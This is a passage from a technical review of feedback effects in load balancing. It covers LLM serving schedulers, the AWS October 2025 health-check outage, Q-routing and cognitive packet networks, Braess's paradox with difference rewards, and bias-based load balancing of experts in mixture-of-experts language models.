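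Moving running requests can correct a bad assignment, but it can also make congestion worse. In a separate test with eight instances, Da and Kalyvianaki ran the full version of Llumnix, which moves requests together with their caches. Requests took an average of 6.3 seconds at 19 requests per second and 106 seconds at 20. They think the transfers competed with normal traffic for the same connections. If so, the feedback was positive, since slower serving leaves more requests that need moving. But they used Llumnix's default policy for moving requests, and a better-tuned one might not have slowed so sharply at that rate.

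### Projecting load from the balancer's own records

A balancer can account for requests it has just sent without waiting for the server to report them. *RouteBalance* (Da and Kalyvianaki, 2026) does this in a scheduler that chooses both a model and an instance of that model for each request. vLLM updates its load gauges only when it completes a processing step, so they lag behind the real workload. Polling every instance for every request would also add network traffic.

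RouteBalance collects requests for at most 50 to 200 milliseconds, depending on load, and reads every instance's gauges once per round. Because all the traffic passes through it, it can also track how many requests each instance has in progress. If an instance has 12 unfinished requests and its gauge shows 9 running, RouteBalance counts the other 3 as waiting. It also estimates how many tokens each instance has yet to generate, and lowers the estimate as tokens stream back. The paper calls this dead reckoning, after the navigation method of estimating a position from the last known one and the movements since.

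After each assignment, RouteBalance adds the new request to its estimate before it considers the next one. On an instance with a queue, the predicted time is

prompt time + τ(L + D/n),

where τ is the time per token, L is the expected length of the answer, n is the number of running requests and D is the number of tokens still to be generated. Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, L is 200, n is 10 and D is 3,000. The request's own answer takes 4 seconds and the queue adds 6. If RouteBalance sends it there, D rises to 3,200, and an identical request would now face a delay 0.4 seconds longer. An instance that was slightly slower a moment ago may now be the better choice. The self-load effect enters the next decision immediately, before any gauge has changed.

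The paper tested RouteBalance on 28 graphics processors running models of four sizes. It was faster than a version that decided on one request at a time in 47 of 48 comparisons. These comparisons do not isolate the benefit of avoiding herding, because the single-request version decided too slowly and began to build its own queue at 24 requests per second.

Dead reckoning depends on one scheduler handling all the traffic. If several balancers share the same instances, as in a system that spans several regions, each would have records of only its own requests. They would have to share those records or go back to old reports. Errors in the predicted length of an answer also remain until that answer ends, although the count of requests in progress stays exact.

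### Balancing load against cache reuse

Each new request in a conversation usually repeats everything said so far. The instance that handled the previous turn can therefore reuse its KV cache and skip most of the prompt processing. This creates positive feedback, because serving a conversation makes an instance the fastest one to continue it.

Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, studied this trade-off using a year of records covering 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform. The platform's balancer first selects the few least loaded instances, then picks the one of these likely to have the most reusable cache. When load was low, one heavy user's requests stayed mostly on a single instance. When load was high, the balancer spread them over many, so several instances stored copies of the same conversation and had less memory for other users.

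They then simulated 5 to 20 instances under four rules. Round robin and a rule that always chose the least loaded instance reused little of the cache, even with plenty of memory, because successive turns went to different instances. Tying each user permanently to one instance made load extremely uneven. The fourth rule sent each request to the instance with the most reusable cache, or to the least loaded one if no instance had any. It reused far more of the cache, and the busiest instance's token rate stayed within 5% to 7% of the average.

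The positive feedback did not grow without limit, because an instance's cache attracts only later turns of the same conversations. Many conversations in the records had just one turn, and the balancer could send these to less busy instances. Nixon and colleagues caution that workloads with fewer of these single-turn requests may be harder to balance. The simulation also gave the balancer the exact current load, so the low imbalance does not show how the rule would perform with old reports.

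Moving the cache instead of the request is often too slow. The cache for a 100,000-token conversation on one of the models is about 27 gigabytes, which takes 2.7 seconds to send over a link that carries 10 gigabytes per second. But about half of repeat requests from the same user to the same model arrived within a tenth of a second of the previous one.

### The health checks in the AWS outage of October 2025

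A health check is a load report with only two values, pass and fail, and only servers that pass receive traffic. Such checks took working capacity out of service during the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 20 October 2025, as Amazon describes in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025).

The outage began with a timing error in the software that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database service. The error left the service's regional address record empty. Other AWS systems depended on DynamoDB, including the one that launches virtual machines. After the database recovered, a backlog delayed the network settings of newly launched machines.

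The system that checks the health of AWS's Network Load Balancers began using some machines before their settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the load balancer's nodes and the servers behind them were healthy. These failures repeatedly removed capacity from the address records until later checks passed and restored it.

The alternating results put extra load on the checking system, which slowed down. The delayed checks triggered an automatic failover, which directs traffic away from an entire availability zone (a separate group of data centres). Customers saw connection errors where the remaining capacity was too small for their traffic. At 9:36 a.m. Pacific time, engineers turned off automatic failover, and the healthy capacity came back into service. They turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., after the virtual machine service had recovered.

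The timing error, the late network settings and the false check failures were plain faults. The checks alternated between pass and fail, much as load oscillates under a herding load balancer, but the cause was different. Under herding, a server reports a long queue because the balancer sent it too much traffic, and recovers because the balancer stops sending it traffic. The AWS checks failed because network settings were missing, regardless of the traffic on the node.

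Feedback probably began when the checking system's results added to its own work. Changes of status increased the load, which delayed later checks. If those delays caused further changes of status, the feedback was positive. Amazon's account covers events up to the failovers but does not establish that the failovers added to the checking load. It describes a clearer case of positive feedback earlier in the outage, when the system that manages the physical servers fell so far behind that its tasks timed out, and each retry added to the queue.

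Switching off failover stopped the loss of capacity, whether or not there was a closed loop, because failed checks could no longer cause capacity to be removed. Amazon also said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger a failover. Like the ARPANET's cap on changes in link cost, such a limit restricts the damage that one round of bad measurements can do.

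## Routers that learn from the delays of their own packets

The routers and load balancers described so far turn measurements into decisions using a rule that an engineer wrote. In reinforcement learning, a program learns its own rule by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. It estimates the reward each action will bring, usually takes the action with the best estimate, and corrects that estimate using the reward it receives. It also has to explore, sometimes trying an action with a lower estimate, because it can't learn about actions it never takes.

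### Q-routing

Boyan and Littman (1994), in *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*, put such a learner in every node of a simulated network and called the method Q-routing. Each node keeps a table with an entry Q(d, y) for every destination d and neighbour y. The entry is the time the node expects a packet to take to reach d by way of y, and the node sends each packet to the neighbour with the lowest entry. That neighbour at once returns its own estimate, t, of the time remaining. The node knows how long the packet waited in its queue (q) and how long it took to send (s), so it changes the entry by

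η(q + s + t − Q(d, y)),

where η is the learning rate, usually 0.5. Suppose the entry is 20, the packet waited for 6 units of time and took 1 to send, and the neighbour expects another 9. The new evidence puts the trip at 16, so the entry falls to 18.

Like the ARPANET's first method, Q-routing builds each node's estimates from those of its neighbours. Unlike that method, it uses measured times and moves each estimate only part of the way towards a new measurement, which is a form of damping. But each node still sends all its packets for a destination to one neighbour at a time.

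Boyan and Littman give their fullest results for an irregular grid of 36 nodes. At low load, Q-routing took a while to learn the layout and then delivered packets about as fast as fixed shortest paths, which are optimal when queues are short. At high load, the shortest paths failed because two nodes in the centre became congested. Of the 1,260 routes between pairs of nodes, 570 passed through one of them and 573 through the other. Q-routing learned to send some of the traffic on a longer route across the top of the grid, so the network could carry much more traffic before delivery times rose steeply. It also adapted quickly when the experimenters cut links or switched all the traffic from vertical to horizontal.

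### Why traffic does not return to a cleared path

Q-routing also adapted quickly when the load rose. When the load fell again, it adjusted much more slowly and never got back to the shortest paths.

A node updates its delay estimate only for the neighbour it uses, so an estimate that is too high can persist. Suppose the route through A takes 10 units of time when it is clear and the route through B takes 14. Congestion builds up on A, one packet takes 30, and the node raises its estimate for A from 10 to 20. It now sends everything through B. When the congestion clears, A takes 10 again, but the node sends no packets that way, so its estimate stays at 20. Every packet takes 4 units longer than it needs to until something pushes the estimate for B above 20. An estimate that is too low is soon corrected, because the node uses that route and measures its real delay.

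Random exploration would fix this, but Boyan and Littman point out that packets sent in a poor direction lengthen the queues for all the others, and that exploration would never end in a network that keeps changing. They instead tried a version called full echo, in which a node requests current estimates from all its neighbours before every decision. The simulation carried these messages on a separate channel, so they added no traffic.

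At low load, full echo matched the shortest paths. At high load, it kept moving most of the cross-network traffic back and forth between the centre of the grid and the top. It still beat fixed shortest paths at high load, but basic Q-routing beat both. The paper gives no size or period for these swings, but the mechanism looks the same as on the ARPANET, where routers had fresh information and responded to it in an all-or-nothing way. In basic Q-routing, outdated entries wasted time at low load, but at high load they acted as damping by keeping traffic from rushing back to a route that had just emptied. Boyan and Littman knew of no algorithm that did best at every load.

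Predictive Q-routing, which Choi and Yeung introduced in 1996, tests neglected routes at intervals. A node stores the lowest time it has estimated for each neighbour and, while a neighbour goes unused, gradually lowers its prediction for that neighbour towards the stored figure. In the example, a recovery rate of 0.5 per unit of time brings the prediction for A from 20 down to 14 after 12 units, and the node sends a packet that way soon afterwards. If the trip is quick, the node raises the recovery rate and tries again sooner. If the route is still congested, it lowers the rate and waits longer. The probes are ordinary packets, so the method explores mainly where a route is likely to have recovered. Too high a rate would bring back the problem of full echo, especially if many nodes share a bottleneck and test it at about the same time.

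Andrag's *Reinforcement learning for routing in communication networks* (2003) describes Q-routing as converging towards an optimal solution. Boyan and Littman's results suggest that this happens only if packets keep testing the routes that look bad.

### Cognitive packets

The cognitive packet network, which Gelenbe (2009) describes in *Steps Toward Self-Aware Networks*, uses separate packets to explore routes and to carry data. Small "smart packets" search for routes. When one reaches its destination, an acknowledgement travels back along its route with the measurements it collected. "Dumb packets" carry the data along the best route found so far, and the source writes the full route into each of them. *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Routing* calls this division an explicit representation of the dilemma of whether to explore or to exploit what a system already knows.

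Each node steers smart packets with a small neural network that has one neuron per outgoing link. The reward is one divided by the quantity to minimise, such as delay, and the node compares each new reward with a running average of earlier ones. If delays have been around 50 milliseconds, the average reward is about 20 per second. A packet that takes 40 milliseconds gives a reward of 25, so the node strengthens the link it used. A packet that takes 60 milliseconds gives about 17, so the node weakens that link and strengthens the others. If delay rises everywhere, new rewards fall below the average until the average adjusts, and the node weakens whichever link it has just used, even though the alternatives may be no better.

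One smart packet for every five dumb ones was enough to achieve most of the improvement in service. Smart packets and acknowledgements are each about a tenth of the length of a full data packet, so they add about 4% to the traffic. (The article prints 0.04%, apparently a fraction mistaken for a percentage.) *Data Driven SMART Intercontinental Overlay Networks*, a 2015 paper, applied the same learning rule to round-trip delay, but let the source choose among whole paths instead of having each node choose the next hop.

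Gelenbe also tested a slower, more careful way of choosing paths. The source combined the first half of one measured path with the second half of another and used the result if its estimated delay was lowest. This helped slightly in light traffic. With heavy background traffic and more than 300 packets per second, the original method did significantly better. Gelenbe attributes this to the older data behind the combined estimates.

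### The case for letting routes switch

Gelenbe and Gellman (2007) argued in *Can Routing Oscillations be Good?* that switching routes can have benefits in a network of this kind, although engineers since the ARPANET had treated route oscillation as a fault. Gelenbe explained the reasoning in a later article. A route delivers packets while it is in use, even if the source soon abandons it, so time spent on it is not wasted. Each packet carries its own route, so when the source switches, packets already on their way stay on the old route and only later ones take the new one. On the ARPANET, a change in link costs could redirect packets in mid-journey.

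Gelenbe reports an experiment on real machines connected in the layout of the Swiss education and research network. Twenty-four sources each sent a steady 1.66 Mb/s to one destination, which had four incoming links of 10 Mb/s. Each link could carry at most six flows, which took up 9.96 Mb/s, and smart packets and acknowledgements pushed the total slightly over capacity. The sources chose paths to minimise delay, and the experimenters measured the average delay, the rate at which a source left a path and came back to it, and the share of packets lost at the destination, in the buffer that puts them back in order.

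They controlled switching in two ways. The first was Gao and colleagues' rule of moving to a faster path only with probability P. The rate of oscillation rose with P. Switching reduced the average delay but caused packets to arrive out of order, and the reordering buffer, which has limited room, dropped some. A P of about 0.01, or a little higher, kept most of the reduction in delay while limiting packet loss.

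In the second, a source switched only if the expected improvement exceeded a threshold, which is hysteresis in the usual sense. When the threshold was very low, delay was high because sources responded to noise in the measurements. As the threshold rose, delay fell, then increased again once the threshold ruled out useful moves. The rate of oscillation also fell at first but soon levelled off.

These results support restrained switching much more than oscillation. At the best setting, sources ignored about 99 of every 100 recommendations to move, and the value of P is within the range that had worked well for Gao and colleagues. The load also left unusually little room for error, because any division other than six flows per link overloads at least one link while another has spare capacity. Sources that never moved would fit only by luck. Once the sources were evenly divided, further switching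 would probably have gained them little. The experiment compared different amounts of switching but did not test a fixed division chosen in advance.

Switching routes has a clearer advantage when conditions change for reasons other than the routing itself. On another test-bed, with 46 nodes, failures spread from machine to machine like a computer worm while repairs followed at one node per second. Loss and delay were significantly lower when the network kept choosing routes than when the experimenters fixed them at the start. The effect of reordering also depends on what the packets carry. In *An Implementation of Voice over the Cognitive Packet Network* (2014), the receiver discards any packet that arrives after its playback time, so delays from reordering cause lost speech.

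### A road that makes every journey longer

In all these systems, each node or source looks for the fastest route for its own packets. Even if their choices settle completely, all of them can end up with slower routes than under a pattern they would not choose. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) illustrates this with six travellers on a small road network.

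Two routes lead from one town to another. Each has a narrow road, where the delay is 10x when x travellers use it, and a wide road, where the delay is 50 + x. The narrow road comes first on the upper route and last on the lower route. With three travellers on each route, everyone's delay is 30 + 53 = 83. A short link with a delay of 10 + x then opens between the two midpoints, so a traveller can take the upper route's narrow road, the link and the lower route's narrow road. The table shows what happens as the travellers move to this new route one at a time.

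| Travellers on the new route | Cost on the upper route | Cost on the lower route | Cost on the new route | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 83 | – | 498 |
| 1 (from the upper route) | 82 | 93 | 81 | 524 |
| 2 (one from each) | 92 | 92 | 92 | 552 |

The first traveller to switch to the new road saves 2 but adds 10 to the travel time of each of the three people on the lower route, because their narrow road is now busier. One of those three then switches too, which cuts their own travel time from 93 to 92. After that, nobody can gain by changing route alone, so the system is at a Nash equilibrium. It does not oscillate or drift, but everyone's travel time is 9 higher than before the road opened, and closing the road would help them all. Damping cannot remove this effect, known as Braess's paradox, because it does not change the equilibrium.

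### Rewarding each router for the difference it makes

Wolpert and Tumer's remedy is to change what each router tries to achieve. Let G be the performance of the whole network, such as the total cost with a minus sign. The obvious choice is to reward every router by G itself, so that none can gain at the others' expense. But in a large network G depends on what hundreds of routers do, and a single router can hardly detect the effect of its own choices in it. Wolpert and Tumer therefore use a difference reward:

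G(everyone) − G(everyone except this router).

This reward is called the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees the world as if he had never been born. Its second term does not depend on what the router does, so any change in the router's behaviour changes the reward by exactly as much as it changes G. Subtracting that term also removes much of the noise from the other routers.

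In the road example, the total delay for the other five travellers is 393 if the first mover stays at home. If she takes her old route, the total for all six is 498, so she adds 105. If she takes the new route, the total is 524, so she adds 131. The new road reduces her own delay by 2 but lowers her difference reward by 26, so she keeps to her old route and the paradox does not arise.

A real router cannot compute the second term exactly, because it would have to know everything its packets affect. In their simulations, Wolpert and Tumer approximated the term by removing all traffic to the same destination, and each router estimated its reward from the most similar situation it had met before. Routers that always took the lowest-cost path had complete information about recent loads throughout the network, yet their cost per packet was up to 32% higher than that of the learning routers. The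 learning routers also almost always avoided Braess's paradox.

The experiments provide less evidence about oscillation. The delay at a router depended on its load averaged over a window of past steps, so it changed slowly, and Wolpert and Tumer deliberately set aside the problem of outdated information. Their approximation also ignores how one router's choices alter what the others learn. The proof guarantees that a router which improves its own reward also improves G if the other routers keep their choices fixed. If many change at once, they can still overshoot. For a small amount of traffic, the difference reward is close to the marginal delay of the two-link model, which rises more steeply with load than delay does. A network that uses difference rewards may therefore settle on a better distribution of traffic but need more damping to reach it.

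### Lodestar and the latency of its own choices

*Lodestar* (Lim, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses online learning to route requests for a language model. For each request, it predicts how long every instance would take to produce the first token and picks the one with the shortest predicted time. Its gateway records the state of the cluster when the request arrives, including the queues, memory use and the share of the prompt that each instance has in its cache. The gateway reads queue lengths and memory use every 100 milliseconds, but counts the tokens in progress from its own records. The recorded state and the actual time to the first token form a training example, and Lodestar retrains a small neural network after every 1,000 new examples.

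Lim and colleagues show why a router's predictor has to keep learning. They trained one on requests routed by two simpler rules, and it was fairly accurate on other requests from the same data. When it took over the routing, its predictions became far too optimistic and no longer ranked the instances correctly, because its own choices had put the cluster into conditions it had not been trained on. They call this a circular dependency and acknowledge that retraining narrows the gap but does not remove the dependency.

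The neural network receives no input that identifies an instance. Lim and colleagues argue that if it did, it might link one instance with good performance and send it too much traffic, then send it too little after the next round of training. The design also avoids the fault in Q-routing. If an instance has had no requests for a while, its empty queue is still visible, and the network can predict a short wait based on other instances that had empty queues.

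A learner of this kind can still lack experience of some conditions, such as a nearly full cluster. Lodestar therefore sends some requests to a random instance and trains on the 5,000 most recent examples plus up to 5,000 older ones selected for variety. When the proportion of prompt text shared between requests jumped from 5% to 50%, a version that kept only recent examples took 2.39 times as long on average to produce the first token. Lodestar also uses a fixed rule when its inputs fall outside the range it has trained on. It chooses at random among instances with nearly equal predictions, which should reduce herding.

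Across the tests, the best-known existing rule, which weighs cache reuse against load, took 1.41 times as long as Lodestar to produce the first token. Lodestar reached this level after about five minutes of learning. In the test with the jump in shared text, Lodestar also set off positive feedback. As it learned to favour instances with useful caches, those caches became more specialised, which made the same instances faster for similar requests and strengthened the preference. This feedback lowered latency. Because the predictor also accounts for load, a growing queue should limit how many requests concentrate on those instances.

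It is harder to judge whether the loop is stable from one training round to the next. At 20 requests per second, 1,000 examples take 50 seconds to collect, so a swing between rounds would last minutes and show up in each instance's share of the traffic over time. Lim and colleagues report latency over time, but only the total number of requests per instance. They also do not test a version that uses instance identities, or one without random choices, so they support those two features only by reasoning.

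One test does show a long disturbance. When the cluster's memory is more than 80% full, Lodestar normally restricts requests that begin with the same text to two instances, so that requests don't push each other's caches out of memory on every instance. Without this restriction, the average time to the first token rose from 1.9 to 3.2 seconds. About 15 minutes into the run, the recent average began a climb that lasted more than six minutes and peaked near 12 seconds, while with the restriction it stayed below 7. Lost caches would explain the climb even if load did not swing between instances, and an average over the whole cluster cannot show whether it did.

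## Balancing the load of experts inside a language model

Many large language models contain their own routers. In these mixture-of-experts models, most layers include a set of separate sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token of text to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than it uses for any one token.

The router in each such layer scores every expert for the token and selects the K experts with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. Suppose a layer has 64 experts, K is 8 and a batch of training text contains 32,768 tokens. The router then makes 262,144 assignments, and an even split would give each expert 4,096.

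Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, measure imbalance by the maximal violation, or MaxVio:

MaxVio = (load of the busiest expert − fair share) / fair share.

MaxVio is zero when the load is split evenly among the experts. If all 32,768 tokens select the same expert, that expert has eight times its fair share and MaxVio is 7, the highest value possible in this layer. With E experts and K selected per token, the maximum is E/K − 1.

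### How routing concentrates on a few experts

The router and the experts learn together, which creates positive feedback. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early on gets more training and becomes better at processing them. The router then learns to score that expert higher and sends it still more tokens, while the others get less training and improve more slowly.

In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, Hou and Yurtsever (2026) trained a model with 64 experts per layer and no balancing. Over the last 2,000 training steps, MaxVio averaged 6.08, so the busiest expert in a typical layer processed nearly nine tenths of all tokens. About 45% of experts received less than a quarter of their fair share, and 16% received less than a hundredth. The same expert was the busiest at almost every step, so the imbalance was runaway drift rather than oscillation.

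Such drift wastes parameters, since experts that receive few tokens learn little. It also slows training when the experts run on different processors, because the layer has to wait for the busiest one. An overloaded expert's output arrives later but is just as good, so its score does not get worse as an overloaded server's would. Any negative feedback has to come from a separate balancing rule.

### A penalty or a bias

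The older remedy adds a penalty, the auxiliary loss, to the quantity that training tries to reduce. The penalty is

α · Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where fᵢ is the share of assignments that go to expert i, Pᵢ is its average score and α sets the strength. A high score adds most to the penalty when the expert is already busy, so training lowers the scores of busy experts. But the router's parameters now have to serve two goals. Wang and colleagues found that a small α left the load uneven, while a large α made the model worse at predicting text.

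Their alternative, the loss-free rule, adds a bias bᵢ to each expert's score when the router makes its selection. After every batch it updates the bias by

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(average load − load of expert i).

An expert's bias rises by u, normally 0.001, when the expert receives too few tokens, and falls by u when it receives too many. Suppose a token's scores are 0.52 for expert A and 0.50 for expert B, and their biases are −0.015 and +0.010. Adding the biases gives 0.505 and 0.510, so the router ranks B above A. It still weights B's output by the original 0.50, so the bias changes only which experts process the token.

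The rule has to compute the bias from the previous batch. A language model learns to predict each token from those before it, and a bias computed from the current batch would let later tokens affect how the model processes earlier ones. The feedback is therefore delayed by one step.

The rule worked well for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. On text held back from training, the larger model's MaxVio was 0.04 with the rule and 0.52 with the auxiliary loss. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was also slightly lower with the rule, at 7.92 compared with 7.97. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, the AI company where the method originated, later used it to train its V3 and V4 models.

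### Why a fixed step never settles

A simple model shows how the bias behaves close to balance. Let e be an expert's shortfall as a fraction of its fair share, so a negative e means overload. Suppose the shortfall is d when the bias is zero, and each unit of bias raises the load by S times the fair share. Then

e = d − S·b.

Under the loss-free rule, e moves by Su per batch, always towards zero. Wang and colleagues also tried a linear variant, in which the bias changes by k·e, so that large errors get large corrections. In that case

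e(t+1) = (1 − kS) · e(t),

which has the same form as the router with two links. The table shows the shortfall in per cent for Su = 0.25 and kS = 0.5.

| Rule | Start | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step | 60 | 35 | 10 | −15 | 10 | −15 |
| Linear | 60 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 1.9 |

The fixed step corrects an error of 10 by as much as an error of 60, so it overshoots and then alternates between two values indefinitely. Its effective k is u/|e|, which grows without limit as the error shrinks, so no choice of u makes exact balance stable. A smaller u only makes the swings smaller. Far from balance, however, a fixed step limits how much the rule can overcorrect, much as the ARPANET's cap limited changes in link cost.

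Wang and colleagues tested several values of the step u and chose 0.001. A step of 0.0001 balanced the load poorly early in training, while a step of 0.01 made the biases fluctuate later on, which worsened the balance. The scores in these models lie between 0 and 1, and an expert that needs a bias of 0.1 would take 1,000 batches to reach it with a step of 0.0001, 100 with 0.001 and 10 with 0.01.

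The linear variant balanced the load slightly better than the fixed step, with a MaxVio of 0.028 to 0.040 against 0.044. Its perplexity was slightly worse, at 9.51 to 9.53 against 9.50, so the researchers kept the fixed step, although differences this small may be due to chance. The paper defines the error as a number of tokens, but these tests probably used a fraction of the fair share. If the error had been a number of tokens, an imbalance of 1% would have moved a bias by about 2 even with k = 0.001, more than the whole range of the scores.

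They instead used the linear variant for routers whose scores come from the softmax function. Softmax makes the scores of all the experts add up to 1, so the gap between two experts' scores also depends on all the other scores, which makes the biases harder to adjust.

### A proof that the swings stay bounded

Han and Zhong describe balancing as an assignment problem in which each token must get K experts, each expert must get its fair share of tokens, and the total score should be as high as possible. The biases act like the prices in Kelly's model of congestion, since lowering an expert's bias makes tokens less likely to be sent to it. Solving the whole problem for every layer and batch would take too long, so the loss-free rule takes a single step towards the solution each time.

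For a layer with E experts, they prove that once an expert's load is within E − 1 tokens of its fair share, it stays within that band. The proof has two parts:

- A token leaves one expert for another only if the latest changes in bias reversed their order. All changes have the same size, so the expert it joins must have been in a less loaded state than the expert it leaves, where the possible states are above, at or below the fair share. An overloaded expert therefore cannot gain tokens, and an underloaded one cannot lose any.
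- If u is small enough, at most one token per batch can move from any given expert to any other. An expert's load can therefore change by at most E − 1 tokens at a time.

If one of 64 experts is 10 tokens above its fair share, it can lose up to 63 tokens in the next batch, which would leave it 53 below. From there it can only gain, again by no more than 63. The load may move above and below the fair share forever, but it will stay within 63 tokens of it. In the paper's experiments the fair share is about 24,600 tokens, so 63 tokens is only 0.26% of it. The paper also states that every load enters this range in finite time.

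The theorem assumes that the scores are the same in every batch and that there are no ties. In real training, each batch brings new text and the router keeps changing. The theorem also needs a very small u. For any two experts, each token has a gap between its two scores, and u must be less than half the smallest difference between two tokens' gaps. All the gaps lie between −1 and 1, and a batch in these experiments has about 262,000 tokens, so some gaps must be extremely close together. This means u must be below about 0.000004, and the usual value of 0.001 is about 260 times larger. With a step that small, a bias would need more than 25,000 batches to reach 0.1. So the theorem explains why the rule corrects itself without running away, but it does not predict the size of the swings in a real model.

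Han and Zhong also analyse scores that vary randomly from batch to batch, and derive a guarantee for certain step sizes. One scheme they analyse this way multiplies the error by u/n at batch n, so the damping increases over time. In their tests, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with this scheme ended with almost the same imbalance as one trained with the fixed step (0.0889 against 0.0893), but predicted text slightly less well. A shrinking step would also respond slowly if the training data changed late in the run.

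The auxiliary loss produced the lowest imbalance in these tests, at 0.074, and the worst predictions. This differs from the result of Wang and colleagues, probably because the coefficient α was 1 in these tests and 0.001 in theirs.

### Proportional, integral and derivative control

Control engineers distinguish three ways to respond to an error. Applied to an expert's bias, the combined rule is

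b(t) = K_P · e(t) + K_I · [e(0) + … + e(t)] + K_D · [e(t) − e(t−1)].

Proportional control uses the current error, integral control uses the sum of all errors so far, and derivative control uses the latest change. If an expert's shortfall has been 0.6, 0.3 and then 0.2, these three quantities are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.1. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D are the gains.

Hou and Yurtsever show that the linear variant is integral control, because a bias that changes by k·e per batch is k times the sum of past errors. The loss-free rule is integral control of the error's sign. They describe the auxiliary loss as roughly proportional control. If the main training goal pushes towards imbalance, some imbalance must remain when training settles, because the auxiliary loss has to cancel that push and its own push is proportional to the imbalance.

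The simple model above shows how severe this limitation is when feedback arrives one batch late. With proportional control alone,

e(t+1) = d − K_P·S·e(t).

The equilibrium error is d/(1 + K_P·S) and the loop multiplier is −K_P·S. The rule is stable only while K_P·S is below 1, so it cannot reduce the error below half of d without causing growing swings. Hou and Yurtsever tested five proportional gains on a 64-expert model. The best gain left MaxVio at 2.86, a little under half of the 6.08 measured without balancing. With ten times that gain, MaxVio was 5.33 and about 95% of the changes in bias reversed the previous one. Real loads do not respond linearly, so the close agreement with the predicted limit of half may partly be luck.

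Integral control has no such limit. Its equilibrium is at e = 0, where the sum of past errors holds the bias at the value needed for balance.

Integral control is also less sensitive to noise than proportional or derivative control. Because the text varies from batch to batch, an expert's load typically differs from its fair share of 4,096 tokens by about 300 in the reported runs. The bias responds to a fluctuation only after that batch is over. If an error alternates between +1 and −1, the integral term only moves the bias between 0 and K_I, because successive errors cancel. The proportional term swings between −K_P and +K_P, and the derivative term between −2K_D and +2K_D.

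### Integral control through a change of data

Hou and Yurtsever therefore use the integral term alone. They trained models on books for 16,500 steps, then switched abruptly to code for another 16,500. The table gives MaxVio averaged over the last 2,000 steps and over all layers.

| Balancing | 16 experts | 32 experts | 64 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.44 | 5.13 | 6.08 |
| Auxiliary loss | 0.80 | 1.02 | 1.27 |
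| Loss-free rule | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Integral control | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Perplexity was nearly the same in every case. The balanced results are means of six runs, and at 64 experts the gap between integral control and the loss-free rule is far larger than the variation between runs. Right after the switch, imbalance rose briefly under integral control because its biases fitted the old data most closely.

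The comparison favours integral control in two ways. First, these models use softmax scores, and Wang and colleagues had already replaced the fixed step with the linear variant for such scores. The winning method is close to that variant, so the test mainly confirms their choice. Second, at each model size, Hou and Yurtsever chose whichever of nine values for their own gain gave the best balance after the switch, but they kept the loss-free step at the recommended 0.001. A step of 0.0001 balanced slightly better in a coarser search, though they considered the two settings indistinguishable.

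The measurements also show oscillation directly. At the chosen gain, integral control halved the share of the error that came from swings longer than 100 steps. But it added a sharp peak at the fastest possible swing, where an expert is overloaded at one step and underloaded at the next. The paper attributes this peak to experts nearly tied for selection, which the late bias pushes in and then out again. In the simple model, a multiplier close to −1 would produce such a peak.

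At the highest gains tested, the swings reached the limit of 7, so at each step every token in the batch went to the same expert. Yet no expert was underused on average, because the overload moved from one expert to another, as it does among servers when a load balancer causes herding.

The best gain fell from 0.001 with 16 experts to 0.0003 with 32 and 0.0001 with 64. Softmax scores add up to 1, so they get smaller as the number of experts grows, and the same change in bias probably moves more tokens. A gain that is safe for a small model may therefore be too high for a larger one.

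### Sparser routing with 768 experts

Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ID Balancing*, tested much larger layers at Alibaba's Qwen team. Their models have 768 experts per layer, of which each token uses 3, 5 or 10, and 18.9 billion parameters in total. Their rule combines an integral term with a derivative term that acts only when the imbalance gets worse:

b(t+1) = b(t) + K_I·e(t) + K_D·g·[e(t) − e(t−1)].

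The gate g is 1 if the error has grown in size without changing sign, and 0 otherwise. The integral and derivative gains are both 0.006. If an expert's overload grows from 50% to 80%, the integral term lowers its bias by 0.0048 and the derivative term lowers it by another 0.0018. If the overload falls from 80% to 50%, only the integral term acts, and it lowers the bias by 0.003. After each update, the rule subtracts the average bias from every expert's bias, which does not affect the routing.

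They compared this rule with Quantile Balancing, the method behind the language model Kimi K3. For each token in a batch, Quantile Balancing finds the score an expert would have needed to be selected. It then sets each expert's bias so that the expert would have reached that score for an equal share of tokens, which is 3 in 768 when each token uses three of 768 experts. It calculates the whole correction at once instead of approaching it in steps. Jin and colleagues classify this as a generalised form of proportional control because it keeps no running sum of errors. The label is loose because the method aims for exact balance, while ordinary proportional control needs a remaining error to produce any bias.

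The table gives MaxVio in the main layers of each model.

| MaxVio | Experts per token | Auxiliary loss | Loss-free rule | Quantile Balancing | ID Balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst in any layer at any step | 3 | 70.76 | 211.19 | 31.11 | 15.33 |
| | 5 | 50.48 | 115.82 | 21.16 | 10.33 |
| | 10 | 16.42 | 69.07 | 10.13 | 8.36 |
| Average over training | 3 | 1.72 | 1.94 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| | 5 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
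| | 10 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Average over last 1,000 steps | 3 | 1.48 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| | 5 | 1.03 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| | 10 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

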